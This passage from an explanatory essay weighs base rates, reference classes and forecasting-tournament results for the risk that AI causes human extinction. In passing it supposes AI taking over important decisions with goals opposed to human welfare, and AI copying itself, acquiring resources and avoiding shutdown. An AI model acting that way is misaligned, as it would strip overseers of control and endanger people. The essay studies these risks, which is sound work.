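The five continents together are not homogeneous in this sense. Australia and the Americas, which had no earlier human species, lost 80% of their genera of large mammals, while Africa and Eurasia lost 26%. A forecaster who follows Salmon therefore has to decide which group better matches AI. But when no events have occurred, every division gives the same rate of zero. Human history looks homogeneous if judged only by human extinctions, even though technology has changed from stone tools to hydrogen bombs.

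Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that giving up on frequencies doesn't avoid the reference class problem, because every main interpretation of probability faces some version of it. If probabilities come from dividing the possibilities into equally likely cases, someone has to choose how to divide them. If a probability measures the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, someone has to choose how to describe the set-up. If probabilities are personal degrees of belief, people can hold any consistent set of numbers, but the theory provides no way to choose among them, and adding rules for choosing brings the problem back.

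Hájek suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic. Extinction could then have one probability given that AI is another threatening invention, and a different one given that it is a more capable newcomer. The two don't contradict each other, but a forecaster still has to decide which to use.

An estimate based on mechanism has the same problem. Growiec and Prettner divide the path to "AI doom", by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, into four uncertain questions. Will AI that can do all economically valuable work arrive? Will it take over the most important decisions? Will its goals conflict with human welfare from the start? If not, will they come to do so later because the AI can't correct them? If the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no, the probability of doom is

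0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 19%

Suppose we combine the last two questions and ask only whether the AI's goals will ever conflict with human welfare. With even odds on each of the three questions, the probability falls from 19% to 12.5%. If we then add a fourth question, such as whether the AI will gain the physical means to act on its goals, it falls to about 6%. The result depends on how we divide the path into questions, so even odds are not a neutral choice. Growiec and Prettner offer the 19% only as an illustration. A forecaster who knows something about each step can improve on even odds, and one who knows something about what makes AI dangerous can likewise improve on an arbitrary counting unit.

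### Is a disputed unit useless?

Base rates may still be useful even if no unit is clearly best. In response to the charge of reference class tennis, Freitas-Groff argues that base rates should start a discussion, not end it. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of results can show what range is reasonable and what someone has to assume to reach a high or low figure. In his estimates, for example, the risk rises with the weight given to humans' effect on other animals.

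This reply answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint. Someone who starts at 50% claims that AI would affect us as humans affected large mammals, while someone who starts at 0.017% claims that a century with advanced AI would be no more dangerous than an average past century. People can argue directly about these claims, since both concern how the danger arises. The discussion becomes reference class tennis only if each side repeats its number without defending the claim behind it.

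But the spread includes only the classes that somebody thought of, so it is not a margin of error, and the true risk could lie outside it. Adding more classes wouldn't necessarily help, because they could all share the same flaw.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept Freitas-Groff's reply and still object to using the estimates in public policy. They agree that past disasters and breakthroughs can provide qualitative insights, and they don't object to academic forecasts of the risk. A range that shows which assumptions matter may help a researcher decide what to study next, even if a government can't use it to decide how much to spend.

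Growiec and Prettner agree that AI has no historical precedents or close analogies from which to estimate the risk. In their economic model, however, even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety. A government can therefore make some decisions without choosing a counting unit. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.01%, both the 0.017% and the 50% estimates support it. If it is worth taking only above 1%, just the 50% estimate does, and the decision depends on the unit.

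### How much evidence is needed to reach 10%

A forecaster should expect to adjust a base rate for what is particular to AI, by an amount that depends on the strength of the other evidence. Freitas-Groff recommends adjusting the odds. The forecaster estimates how much more likely the evidence would be if AI were going to cause extinction than if it weren't, then multiplies the starting odds by that ratio.

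The table shows how much the odds would have to change to reach a probability of 10%, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 9:

| Starting count | Starting probability | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | 0.017% | 667 |
| Newcomers: all primates | 0.11% | 100 |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 18 |
| Categories of threatening technology | 5.0% | 2.1 |
| Economic transitions | 16.7% | 0.56 |
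| Newcomers: humans only | 50% | 0.11 |

Suppose each piece of evidence is twice as likely if AI will cause extinction as it is otherwise. Someone who counts centuries needs more than nine independent pieces to reach a 10% probability of extinction, while someone who counts categories of technology needs just over one. The last two counts start above 10%, so reaching 10% from there takes evidence against extinction.

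A factor of 667 is possible. A particular lottery ticket may have a one in ten million chance of winning, yet a newspaper report that it won convinces most people. The report is strong evidence because newspapers rarely print the wrong number. Arguments that AI will seek power are harder to assess because nobody knows how often such arguments are wrong.

The forecaster also has to avoid using the same evidence twice. If she starts from the count of centuries, which isn't based on anything about AI, she can still adjust for the fact that AI may soon exceed human abilities. If she starts from the losses that followed the arrival of humans, she has already used that fact to choose the comparison, so she should adjust only for other evidence, such as people's ability to test AI systems before releasing them.

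### How forecasters chose their starting points

Careful forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still disagreed widely after long discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for probabilities of various disasters and encouraged them to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with good records on shorter-term questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

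Estimates also varied widely within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while another quarter gave 0.25% or less. They add that the participants' written explanations relied on speculation about what AI might do, not on quantitative models. Some explanations did mention base rates, and one team thought the difficulty of killing nearly everyone made extinction very unlikely even on the most generous reading of the base rate. But few participants can have simply counted past centuries, since even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 23 times the figure that count gives.

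The superforecasters also treated the arrival of AI as a source of extra danger, which fits a count of inventions better than a count of centuries. In a survey after the tournament, those who replied gave a median estimate of 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Their median without that assumption had been 0.225%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. A smaller study in 2023 brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks to find out why. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from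 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defines such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The two groups' starting assumptions correspond closely to different counting units. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. The concerned group started from the many extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans. Each side therefore thought the other's conclusion needed unusually strong evidence. A reader of the study's results notes that both sides recognised how hard it is to use base rates for unprecedented events with unclear reference classes.

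The two groups agreed more about AI itself. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives much worse within the next thousand years. But the median date by which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed, which affects how much of the danger falls within this century.

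In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator reported by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. That is about a tenfold increase in the odds, and reaching 10% would take another elevenfold increase. At the time of the study, the sceptics gave such a report only about a 1% chance.

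### Can track records settle the matter?

If one group had been much better at predicting events, we might trust its choice of starting point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by 2025. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

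These results count against assuming that AI will change as slowly as most other things do. But the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule of always predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't occur, so its success is weak evidence about a technology that is changing quickly.

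Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate on these questions, and participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

A longer track record might not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%. They would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of doing better on the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy.

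That number is so large partly because the two forecast different sets of events. If they forecast the same events, about 80,000 would be enough, which is still about 2,000 times the number of tournament questions with answers so far. Good performance on everyday questions would also not prove that someone understood extinction.

The wording of a question can greatly affect the answers when probabilities are this low. Members of the public gave a median estimate of either 5% or about one in 15 million for the chance of human extinction, depending on how the organisers asked. Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

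More recent forecasts haven't removed the doubt. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. That is close to the AI experts' figure from 2022. But users have little incentive to predict extinction, because nobody would be left to reward them for being right.

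Human survival to 2100 wouldn't settle the question either. Someone who gave extinction a 0.38% chance by then gave survival 99.62%, and someone who gave extinction 3% gave survival 97%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.03 to 1.
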